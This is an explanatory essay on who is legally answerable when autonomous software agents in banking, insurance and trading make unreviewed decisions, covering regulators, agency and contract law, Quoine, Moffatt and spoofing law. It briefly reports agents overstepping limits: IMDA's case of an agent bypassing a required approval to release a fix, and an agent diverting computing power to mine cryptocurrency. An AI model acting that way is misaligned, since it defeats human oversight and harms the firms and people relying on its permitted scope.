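# Legal Responsibility for Decisions Made by Autonomous Software Agents in Regulated Finance

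## What an unreviewed decision is and who may have to answer for it

Banks, insurers and brokers now use software that can trade, advise, lend, pay or refuse a claim without a person checking the decision first. When such a decision causes loss or breaks a rule, somebody may have to answer for it, but no single statute determines who. Courts and regulators apply contract law, tort law (the law of civil wrongs), financial regulation and criminal law, most of which judges and legislators developed with human staff in mind.

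An *unreviewed decision* is a single decision that has effects outside the firm and that no person examined before it took effect. Suppose a homeowner reports a leaking pipe to her insurer and uploads photographs and a plumber's invoice. A software agent compares the file with the policy, concludes that the pipe had leaked for months, and sends a refusal because the policy excludes gradual damage. The refusal is an unreviewed decision because no employee sees the file until she calls to complain.

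### The people and companies who might answer

The insurer is the obvious party to answer for the decision. It has the contract with the homeowner, and it is the *deployer*, the firm that uses an agent in its own business. The insurer may also have a *senior manager*, a named individual whom a regulator can hold answerable for an area of the business. Here that might be the head of claims.

An insurer often gets its agent through a supply chain of other companies. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group of lawyers, divides that chain into several roles. Model developers supply the language model that does the reasoning. Tooling providers supply the functions the agent calls, such as a database query. Platform providers offer the software on which others build agents, and system providers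 assemble the finished product. A *vendor* is a company that supplies the deployer with the agent, or with a model or tool inside it. One company can fill several of these roles.

The homeowner may have to bear the loss herself if she misdescribed the leak or never challenges the refusal. In other settings, a customer's own agent may have made the disputed payment. A downstairs neighbour whose ceiling came down is in an even worse position because he has no contract with anyone in the chain, and as IMDA notes, an outsider generally cannot enforce promises that other companies made to one another. The software itself does not have to answer for the decision, because it is not a legal person and has no money or licence to lose.

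The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds the firm responsible first. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator reminded firms that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. Stan's *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026) reports that the FCA warned vendors the same day that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them from any need for authorisation.

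Opinion outside the regulators is much less settled. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) draws on answers from 628 financial firms, AI vendors and financial authorities. Among the authorities, 38% would place primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of industry respondents and 16% of vendors. Both of the latter groups more often preferred to decide case by case. A firm that disagrees with its regulator must still follow the regulator's rules.

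### What makes software an agent

American brokers are most likely to encounter the description of AI agents in Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, because he is an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them. He writes that AI agents complete tasks without human intervention, and that they plan, decide and act towards goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". His examples include trade execution agents, which analyse the market, form a strategy and place the orders. He warns that agents may exceed the authority their users intended, and that they lack the tacit knowledge of a human employee. In short, an *autonomous agent* is software that plans and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each step.

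With fixed-rule automation, by contrast, an insurer could program a system to reject every claim that arrives more than sixty days after the damage. Somebody would have chosen the sixty-day limit, and a court could ask that person why. In this homeowner's case, the agent inferred from photographs that the leak was old, and nobody at the insurer had written a rule about the pipe.

FINRA's distinction is too sharp, though. IMDA points out that many systems combine a language model, which picks the next step, with fixed components such as access controls and partly scripted workflows. The label "agentic" is also unreliable. In *The Mills Review*, a study of retail finance that the FCA's board requested, Mills (2026) complains that people apply it to older rules-based workflows with little real autonomy. His test is whether the system decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to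 use and when to ask a human.

A fixed-rule system can also refuse a claim without human review. With an agent, it is harder to trace the particular outcome to a human choice.

### Five roles for the human

Whether a decision goes unreviewed depends on the person's role in the process. Mills lists five roles, ordered from the least to the most autonomy for the software.

| Human role | What the AI does | Example in the Review | Does a person examine the decision first? |
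|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a task the person defines | Summarises product terms | Yes |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings products with the user's input | Yes |
| Consultant | Recommends or prepares decisions, with guidance from the person | Builds a switching plan and asks for preferences | Usually |
| Approver | Prepares or initiates actions; the person authorises key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval | At the key steps only |
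| Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance | Executes approved actions and logs them | No |

At the observer level, every decision inside the limits goes unreviewed, and the human looks at outcomes afterwards. At the approver level, whether a decision is reviewed depends on which steps count as key. An insurer might require a signature on every payment above £5,000 but none on refusals. It then has an approver for those payments but only an observer for refusals, which are the decisions most likely to hurt a customer. Some steps may go unreviewed even at the consultant level. Mills mostly describes a consultant as someone who decides on the AI's recommendation, but in one passage the system carries out tasks and seeks guidance only "when necessary".

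A decision can also go unreviewed even when the firm has designed a review step. IMDA recounts a case in which an agent had fixed a software bug and needed the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, to authorise the release. The agent found a workaround and released the fix anyway. Mills notes that oversight also suffers when reviewers have too much to check or trust the output too readily. An employee who clicks through two hundred refusals in an hour has formally approved them, but whether she examined any of them is a question of fact.

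The Mills Review covers only retail business. In *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, Kirk, Toms and colleagues caution wholesale firms against assuming that its findings also apply to them. They also identify the approver and observer levels as where senior managers' accountability comes under strain.

### How far firms let agents act alone

Surveys in 2026 found many agents and few that act alone. The Bank of England and the FCA published theirs on 26 October, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main figures. Of 196 firms that replied, 105 completed the full survey with its questions on agents, and 80% of those had deployed them. The reported uses overlap:

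- 80% used agents to support human decisions.
- 46% had agents that could execute actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions.
- 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

No more than 9% expected to use agents for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year.

The 2% figure probably understates how often decisions go unreviewed. An agent that acts within predefined rules may well act with nobody looking, and the 46% figure covers such agents but doesn't distinguish those that refuse claims from those that only move files between queues. Although 94% of the firms had AI policies, principles or standards, DIGIT reports that only about half carried out ongoing monitoring, the one thing an observer is supposed to do.

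凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades by itself. It also cites the UK survey, in which 24% of institutions claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they use and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety.

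Worldwide, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of industry respondents were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still piloting it and 23% further along. These figures don't show how autonomously the systems operate. The UK figures don't establish a trend because they measure different things. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 2% of AI use cases in the regulators' 2024 survey involved fully autonomous decisions, whereas the 2026 figure, also 2%, is a share of firms.

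### Four forms of responsibility

To "answer for" the refused claim can mean four different things, and one refusal may lead to several of them.

The homeowner wants compensation, which she must pursue herself, either in court or, in the UK, through the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves consumers' disputes with financial firms. She can recover the money the policy promised and perhaps the cost of the delay.

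A regulator may also fine the insurer, censure it publicly or restrict its business. It will usually be less concerned about one refused claim than about many similar ones. A fine does not in itself compensate the homeowner, although regulators can often also require a firm to repay its customers.

Regulators can also fine individuals or ban them from the industry. In the UK, a senior manager can be held responsible for a breach in their area if they did not take *reasonable steps* to prevent it. The insurer may therefore have broken the rules even though its head of claims did nothing wrong.

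Criminal liability is the most serious form and the hardest to establish. In common-law countries, the prosecutor must normally prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor may charge the company, a person within it, or both, although a company can be fined but not imprisoned.

### The standards that trigger them

Under *strict liability*, nobody has to prove fault. Ordinary contract debts work this way. If an insurance policy covers a leak, the insurer owes the money however carefully it chose and tested its software. Tort law also has a few strict rules. IMDA discusses *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine and the reservoir's owner had to pay without proof of negligence. Some members of the Singapore group thought an agent that behaves unexpectedly resembles the escaping water, while others were reluctant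 to treat software as a "dangerous thing". Strict liability still needs a trigger, such as a product defect that caused the harm, so it does not make a company liable for everything its agent is involved in.

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused a loss which is not too remote. The insurer's case would turn on whether it tested the agent on old claims, limited what the agent could refuse, and monitored complaints.

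Agents do things nobody predicted, but this makes foreseeability harder to prove in negligence only to a limited extent. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the type of harm, and the exact way it came about matters little. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer might never have imagined the theft, but could certainly foresee that a trading agent might lose people money. Some members of the group argued that everyone now knows agents are unpredictable, so anyone who deploys one has foreseen the risk. If that argument fails and the type of harm is unforeseeable, the victim may have to bear the loss under negligence law even though she did nothing wrong.

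*Knowledge* and *intent* describe a person's state of mind. If managers saw that the agent was wrongly refusing a third of all pipe claims and left it running, they had knowledge. If they set it up to refuse valid claims to save money, they had intent. Many serious offences, including fraud, require knowledge, intent or recklessness, which roughly means taking a risk one knows to be unjustified. When the agent follows its instructions, IMDA says, the law can "look through" it to the person who gave them. When it departs from them, there may be no human intention behind the act.

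### Whose act, what standard, what proof

Every dispute about an unreviewed decision therefore comes down to three questions.

1. Whose act was it? Lawyers call the answer *attribution*, the legal step that treats an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person or company. Liability may be *vicarious*, for a wrong that someone else committed, such as an employee, or *direct*, for one's own breach, such as poor testing or supervision.
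2. What standard applies: strict liability, negligence, knowledge or intent?
3. What must the claimant, regulator or prosecutor prove, and from what evidence?

The answers can differ completely for the same refusal. If the homeowner sues on her policy, the insurer can hardly deny that the refusal was its own, and fault is irrelevant. The dispute is about whether the pipe burst or had leaked for months. If she sues the model developer in negligence, she has to show that a company she never dealt with owed her a duty, and then identify which part of the system went wrong. A prosecutor who alleges fraud has to show that a person was dishonest, even though nobody read the refusal letter before it went out.

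## How agency and contract law bind a firm to what its software does

A company relies on people to do things like sign letters for it, and common-law courts use agency law to decide when a person's act counts as the company's own. Software now does some of this work but does not fit the legal definition of an agent, so courts and legislators have had to bind firms by other means.

### How a person binds a firm

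The usual American reference on agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary by the American Law Institute. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. In a 2026 guide, the law firm FKKS applies it to AI agents. Under the Restatement, agency arises when one person, the *principal*, shows that she wants another, the *agent*, to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees.

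Suppose the insurer in the leaking-pipe case had given the file to an employee whose written instructions let her settle claims for up to £5,000. She would have *actual authority* to offer the homeowner £4,000, and the insurer would have to pay it. Actual authority can also be implied. If she had been settling claims at £6,000 for a year, and managers who saw the payments had never objected, she would probably have authority to settle another at that amount.

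Now suppose the employee offers £8,000. The homeowner hasn't seen the employee's instructions, but she has seen the employee's job title, the insurer's letterhead and an email asking her to agree a figure with the employee. If the homeowner reasonably concludes from these signs that the employee may settle for £8,000, the employee has *apparent authority* and the insurer owes the money. The signs must come from the insurer, because an employee cannot give herself authority by claiming to have it.

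The insurer can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. It does so if it learns what she agreed and then keeps the benefit, for example by relying on the settlement to close the claim.

Authority and ratification determine which promises bind the insurer. The insurer can also be vicariously liable for its employee's wrongs. If the employee carelessly tells the homeowner that she has a year to appeal when she has a month, the insurer may have to compensate her for that negligence, even if it trained and supervised the employee well.

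### Why software is not an agent in law

Software fails the Restatement's definition at the point where the agent has to agree, because it is not a legal person and cannot make agreements. Nor can it owe the duties that the rest of the doctrine expects of an agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, points out that a developer can program a system to behave dutifully, but that this does not put the system under a duty. (In *Mobley v Workday* a US court let claims proceed on the theory that a software vendor was its customers' agent, but a vendor is a company and can be one.)

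It is also unclear who the principal would be. The paper cites Deborah DeMott, an American scholar of agency law, to show that one principal ordinarily delegates to one agent. An AI agent, however, takes instructions from the user and from several companies in its supply chain. Where these conflict, the developer's instructions override the user's for safety and security, so the agent cannot give any one party the undivided loyalty that agency law requires. Nor can it be a *subagent*, an agent's own agent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal.

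The objection about loyalty matters most to customers who believe an agent is on their side. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The agent seems to work for her, but in law she is at best an outsider dealing with the airline. The homeowner who chats with her insurer's claims agent is in the same position.

None of this relieves the insurer of responsibility. Courts can treat software as a firm's instrument, which makes whatever the firm does through it the firm's own act. They took the same approach to much simpler machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by putting the money in. In 2007 the English High Court reached a similar result for insurance software. Insurers had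 set their criteria in advance, and the program then quoted prices, accepted risks and issued policies without referring back to them. The court held that an insurer using the program had undertaken to honour each policy, even if it did not yet know the policy existed. The Singapore Court of Appeal cited both cases in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a judgment on contracts between trading algorithms.

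An outsider who knows the limit of an employee's authority cannot hold the firm to a contract that exceeds it. Firms may not expect that, under the instrument view, they lack this defense when software makes the contract, because a tool has no authority to exceed. A firm that regrets what its software agreed to needs another way out of the contract, usually the law of mistake.

### Statutes for contracts that nobody read

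American legislators settled in the 1990s that software can bind the firm using it. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* describes it as part of a framework that also includes the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Commercial Code.

Section 14 covers automated transactions. Under the Massachusetts version, the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract if the person does something she is free to refuse, and knows or has reason to know that it will cause the software to complete the deal. A homeowner who clicks "accept" under a settlement figure that software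 produced therefore has a contract, if the other requirements for one are met.

The term "electronic agent" is misleading, since such a program is not an agent in the Restatement's sense. Section 14 removes only the objection that no person reviewed the transaction. It assumes that each program belongs to a party. Section 9 of the Act covers attribution, and section 10 covers changes and errors.

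The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that a new Commonwealth model law aims to make enacting it easier for member countries.

The text in UNCITRAL (2025) expressly covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones. Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed or intervened in its formation. Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions. If they have not agreed on one, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

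Article 8 then limits what the other side can do with an unexpected action. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, she may not rely on it if two conditions hold:

- the party to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it; and
- she knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this party did not expect it.

If an insurer's software mistakenly offers a homeowner £6,000 for a £4,000 leak, she can probably hold the insurer to the deal, because nothing about the figure would have warned her of the mistake. But she can hardly claim that she took an offer of £400,000 seriously.

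The Model Law is mainly about contracts, but article 10 applies more broadly. Unless another law provides otherwise, a party that breaks a legal rule cannot avoid the consequences solely because it used an automated system.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine*, software made a binding contract that no human would have made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main *market maker* (a trader who continually offers to buy and sell so that others can trade), accounting for about 98% of the market-making trades. Its Quoter program set prices using data from other exchanges.

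B2C2, an English company, traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had added a fallback "deep price" of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether so the program could keep running if it found too few orders. The trouble developed over six days in April 2017.

1. On 13 April Quoine changed the passwords on several systems but overlooked necessary changes to Quoter. The program lost its outside price feed and stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin.
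2. The existing orders ran down until, on 19 April, very few remained.
3. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. In the thin market the platform calculated that their collateral no longer covered the loans, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.
4. B2C2's software had also run short of orders and had fallen back on the deep price. Its offers at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin became the cheapest on the exchange, and the platform took them.

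In 13 trades the platform credited B2C2 with roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. The two customers did not have enough bitcoin to cover the trades, so their balances went negative.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine had not given users enough notice of the statement to make it part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining defence was that the trades were invalid because of a mistake.

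### The programmer or the reasonable trader

All five judges accepted that two programs can make a contract while their owners know nothing about it. They split over *unilateral mistake*, which applies when one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows it. In Singapore, the contract is void if the other party actually knew of the mistake. If that party merely ought to have known, a court can still set the contract aside, but only if the party also behaved unconscionably. These rules depend on somebody having thought about the deal when it was made, but here the computers traded overnight.

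The four judges in the majority treated the programmer's state of mind as the company's, because a deterministic program does only what its programmer told it to do. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or ought to have known that nobody would accept the deep price except by mistake, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They extended the relevant period up to the moment of contract, so a programmer or operator who later discovers a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it also has the necessary knowledge.

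Boonen passed because he had inserted the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought such trades unlikely and had never considered margin traders, who trade with borrowed money. The majority also doubted that the customers had made the kind of mistake the law requires. The algorithms had arrived at the prices as designed, and the customers' mistake was to believe that the platform would work properly. B2C2 therefore won its contract claim, although it lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

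Jonathan Mance dissented. He held that any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong with a computer. Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority read the same email in his favour, because a man who had planned to profit from a breakdown was unlikely to have reacted that way.

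Mance wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He thought the programmer test required either prophecy or proof that every conceivable trade at the deep price would be a mistake. He would have let Quoine undo the trades under equity, the more flexible branch of law in common-law systems, because equity lets a court refuse to do so where an innocent third party has since bought the coins. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine exchanges before the reversal, but nobody relied on those sales as a reason not to undo the trades.

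Mance's result is more attractive on these facts, but the majority had a serious answer. The parties chose to trade through algorithms and did not bargain for a right to review the results. If a court gives them that right afterwards, every trader on the exchange has to wonder which of its completed trades will stand.

The majority's test is difficult to apply to a non-deterministic agent because it requires tracing the output back to a human decision. Boonen chose the number 10, but if a language model proposes a price, the company that trained it, the developer who built the agent and the employee who wrote its instructions may never have considered that number. The trial judge in *Quoine* foresaw this problem and left it to later cases, in which a computer might "be said to have a mind of its own".

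IMDA warns that a firm in control of an agent could then disclaim liability because the agent behaved unexpectedly. The test also gives the firm a reason not to monitor its agent, since staff who do may notice that it is exploiting other people's errors, and the firm has knowledge from then on. Not monitoring protects the firm only up to a point, because the Singapore court counts deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge.

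Mance's test avoids this problem because it applies even if no programmer thought about the price, but it needs a benchmark. Ether had a market price that anyone could check, and B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges. A disputed insurance claim or a tailor-made loan has no such price, and a trader who overpays by 20% may just have made a bad trade. IMDA is concerned that commercial certainty would suffer if the outcome depended on what a court considered commercially reasonable.

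Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law is closer to Mance's view, since it also depends on what the other party could be expected to know. But the article does not specify when that party must have known it. The timing would have been decisive in *Quoine*, because B2C2's staff knew nothing of the problem overnight but could see it by morning.

### The chatbot that answered for itself

Some firms have tried a bolder defence than pleading mistake. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue even if they had already travelled, but its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount, but did not get it.

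In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees.

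Commentators sometimes cite *Moffatt* for more than it decided. Air Canada did not explain its argument or produce the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal heard almost nothing in its defence. Rivers decided the case under the law of negligent misrepresentation, not agency law. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A firm that could show careful testing and monitoring could argue that it had taken reasonable care, but that argument would not be available if the chatbot's statement had become a term of the contract.

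### When the agent departs from its instructions

Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's policy, and an autonomous agent can depart much further from a firm's instructions. Suppose an insurer instructs its claims agent never to offer more than £5,000. After a long exchange about water damage, the agent offers a homeowner £20,000 and she accepts.

If a human employee had made the offer, the insurer would argue that the employee had no actual authority, and the homeowner would reply that the employee had apparent authority. FKKS expects customers to make the same reply about a software agent on a company's website, arguing that the agent's representations are the company's. The instrument view reaches the same result more directly. The offer came from the insurer, and contract law judges it by how a reasonable person would understand it, so a limit that the homeowner could not see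 makes no difference. She would lose only if she knew of the limit or if the figure was so high that it had to be an error. Apparent authority, the law of mistake and article 8 lead to roughly the same result on that point.

The insurer could cite a remark by the *Quoine* majority, who described the parties as content to abide by their algorithms, at least while these stayed within their "programmed parameters". It would then have to argue that the £20,000 offer fell outside those parameters. A written instruction to a language model hardly counts as a parameter, because the model can fail to follow it. A limit in the code would count, but it would have blocked the offer before it reached the homeowner. No judge in *Quoine* had to decide the point, since both programs worked as designed.

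Ratification is a risk for the insurer too. If the insurer discovers the settlement and still relies on it to close the claim, it has probably ratified the settlement. But it cannot knowingly accept the settlement until somebody checks.

A firm can protect itself by contract. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods all week while staff review the purchases only at the end of the week. The company can negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within that week. A large buyer may well get such a clause. But IMDA's group worried about contracts in which the stronger party gives itself a right to cancel whatever its agent agreed to and leaves the consumer with the risk.

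Contract law doesn't help people who have no contract with the firm. IMDA mentions an agent that began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. If an agent did that to a stranger's computers, the stranger would have to sue in tort, where the instrument view helps victims much less. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by an employee or a legal agent, and software owes no duties and so cannot commit one. The victim generally has to prove that the firm itself was negligent. A firm that replaces an employee with software may therefore be liable only if it was itself at fault, whereas it would have been liable for the employee's negligence even if the firm had done nothing wrong.

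California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. FKKS describes the statute as aimed at that specific argument. The claimant still needs a legal basis for the claim.

### Judging software as a risky agent without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, both professors at Yale Law School, argue that in general nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. They agree that software is a technology that people use and that only people and organisations can be responsible for it. But many legal rules depend on intention, and they worry that if software has none, those who use it may escape liability.

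They propose two remedies. Courts could ascribe intention to a program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or courts could ignore state of mind and apply an objective standard to the people who design, maintain and deploy the program. Those people would have to act reasonably, even where a human defendant would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose. Where the law already sets a stricter standard, as it does for fiduciaries (people entrusted with another's interests), that standard would still apply.

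American law makes a public figure who sues for defamation prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This rule protects liberty, because people who feared liability for honest errors would speak less. That reason does not apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and does not fear being sued.

That is persuasive for the software, but a judgment falls on a person or a company. Under the proposal, a defendant could be liable for something that normally requires knowledge or purpose, on proof only that its system was unreasonably designed. Many people would accept this where the remedy is compensation, but it is harder to accept for a crime such as fraud. Ayres and Balkin point to a milder version for finance, a bill that US senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. It would make people liable for breaches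 of securities law involving AI, without proof of state of mind, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

The essay also leaves open whose conduct a court should judge. Suppose the wrongful refusal of the pipe claim was careless enough to be a legal wrong if an employee had made it. Under the analogy with vicarious liability, the insurer pays if a careful human handler would not have refused the claim, however well the insurer had tested the software. But when Ayres and Balkin discuss false statements by language models, they reject the comparison with a careless journalist and prefer one with a defectively designed product. A court would then examine the software's design, and an insurer with a good testing record might win. Only the comparison with a human handler is fully consistent with their principle that replacing people with software should not lower the duty.

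Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, start from experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional under a particular rule, rather than presuming intention. The law firm Jones Walker explains that they separate the software's status from attribution, so its behaviour can have legal consequences for people and institutions without making it a legal person. The factors could help a court distinguish an agent that worked steadily towards a forbidden result from one that reached it by accident. They would also make trials longer, because the parties would have to argue about each one.

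*Agents Aren't Agents* objects to the analogy between software agents and human ones. It argues that the threat of liability keeps human agents honest because they have money and reputations to lose, and a model has neither. This is a weak reply to Ayres and Balkin, because they would impose the liability on people. The paper's stronger point is that a model has multiple controllers, so a court that wants to hold "the principal" responsible must first choose among the trainer, the host, the developer and the user. In finance, the firm that deploys the agent is the natural choice for a customer's claim, since it selected the agent.

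In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose intervening before harm occurs, by designing agents to obey the law. Such agents should commit fewer wrongs, but someone would still have to pay for the harm when the design failed.

Both the instrument view and the risky-agent view rest on the assumption that a court can find somebody behind the software. Shruti Rajagopalan disputes this assumption in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that corporations, Hindu idols and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom the authorities could find, question and replace, whereas AI agents can act with no identifiable human in that position. The problem is serious when an anonymous agent trades cryptocurrency, but much smaller when a licensed insurer uses an agent, because the insurer has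 a registered address and a head of claims.

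## Trading by algorithm: proving intent and punishing failures of control

A trading algorithm can harm people who have no contract with the firm that runs it. When its orders move a price, everyone who trades at that price gains or loses, and most never learn whose orders moved it. Regulators and prosecutors therefore bring most cases over such harm. They can accuse a firm of fraud, spoofing or some other manipulation, which in the United States usually means proving intent. They can also accuse it of running its algorithm without adequate controls, which they can establish without showing what anyone intended.

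### A program built to cancel its own orders

*Spoofing* means placing orders that one plans to cancel, so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't there. The US Congress banned it in 2010 in a statute that defines it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, was the first person convicted under the statute. Judge Kenneth Ripple set out the facts in his opinion for the appeal court, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

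In one round of copper trading, Coscia's software offered to sell five contracts at 32755 on the exchange's price scale, slightly above the market. It then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Other traders took these for real demand, and the five contracts sold at 32755. The software then did the reverse, bidding for five contracts at 32750 and placing orders to sell 184 contracts at falling prices. When the price dropped, it bought its five and cancelled the sell orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million.

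The cancellations alone proved little, because high-frequency traders cancel about 98% of their orders anyway. The prosecution had a better witness in Jeremiah Park, who had written the two programs. Park testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. He had designed them to cancel the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as the small order had filled, or if anyone began to fill a large one. The trading records fitted his account:

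- On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones.
- Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.
- His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade. For other traders the ratio ranged from 0.91 to 2.64.

Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded against them, and some people did. The jury convicted him on all counts of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison.

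The appeal court upheld the convictions. It held that the statute is clear enough because it covers only traders who already intend to cancel an order when they place it. A trader who places a stop-loss order, which sells once the price falls to a certain level, wants the trade to happen if the price reaches that level, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to fill. The court also held that a jury may infer intent from circumstantial evidence, and that no single piece of evidence has to prove it.

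Automation made Coscia easier to convict because he had paid someone to program the cancellations in advance. That made it harder for him to claim that he had changed his mind, as a person who cancels an order by hand can.

### How a company acquires a state of mind

Coscia stood trial himself. To convict a company, a court must first attribute some person's knowledge or intent to it.

US federal courts readily attribute employees' conduct and knowledge to their company. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v United States* (1909), a company has been criminally liable for what an employee, even a fairly junior one, does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court let a jury add together what several employees knew, but courts have been reluctant to combine employees' states of mind in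 the same way to establish an intent to defraud.

English law started from a much narrower rule. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a shop manager was too junior for his failings to count as the company's own. Only those of the people who were its "directing mind and will" counted, and in a large bank it is hard to show that any of them knew about a particular trade. The Privy Council loosened this rule in *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), where a company's investment manager had secretly bought a large stake in a listed company. It held that the disclosure rule was meant to cover the knowledge of the person who made the purchase, so what he knew counted as the company's knowledge.

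Parliament went further in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company now commits a fraud or other economic crime if a senior manager does so while acting within the authority of the job. The Act defines senior managers by their role in the business, so they need not hold an FCA-approved post. Since September 2025 a large organisation also commits an offence if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent such fraud.

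All of these rules require a human with a guilty mind somewhere in the company. Software does not count as an employee or associate, so even the offence of failing to prevent fraud does not apply if no person committed fraud.

### Manipulation by effect

The FCA and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had already settled with Coscia over the same scheme, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). UK and EU regulators depend less on a witness like Park, because their civil rules on manipulation start with an order's effect on the market.

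Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept after Brexit, covers any order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or that holds a price at an artificial level. It expressly includes algorithmic strategies and cancelled orders. A firm can defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. Under an earlier version of the UK rules, the Court of Appeal held in *Winterflood Securities v Financial Services Authority* (2010) that the regulator did not have to prove that the firm's purpose was to distort the market.

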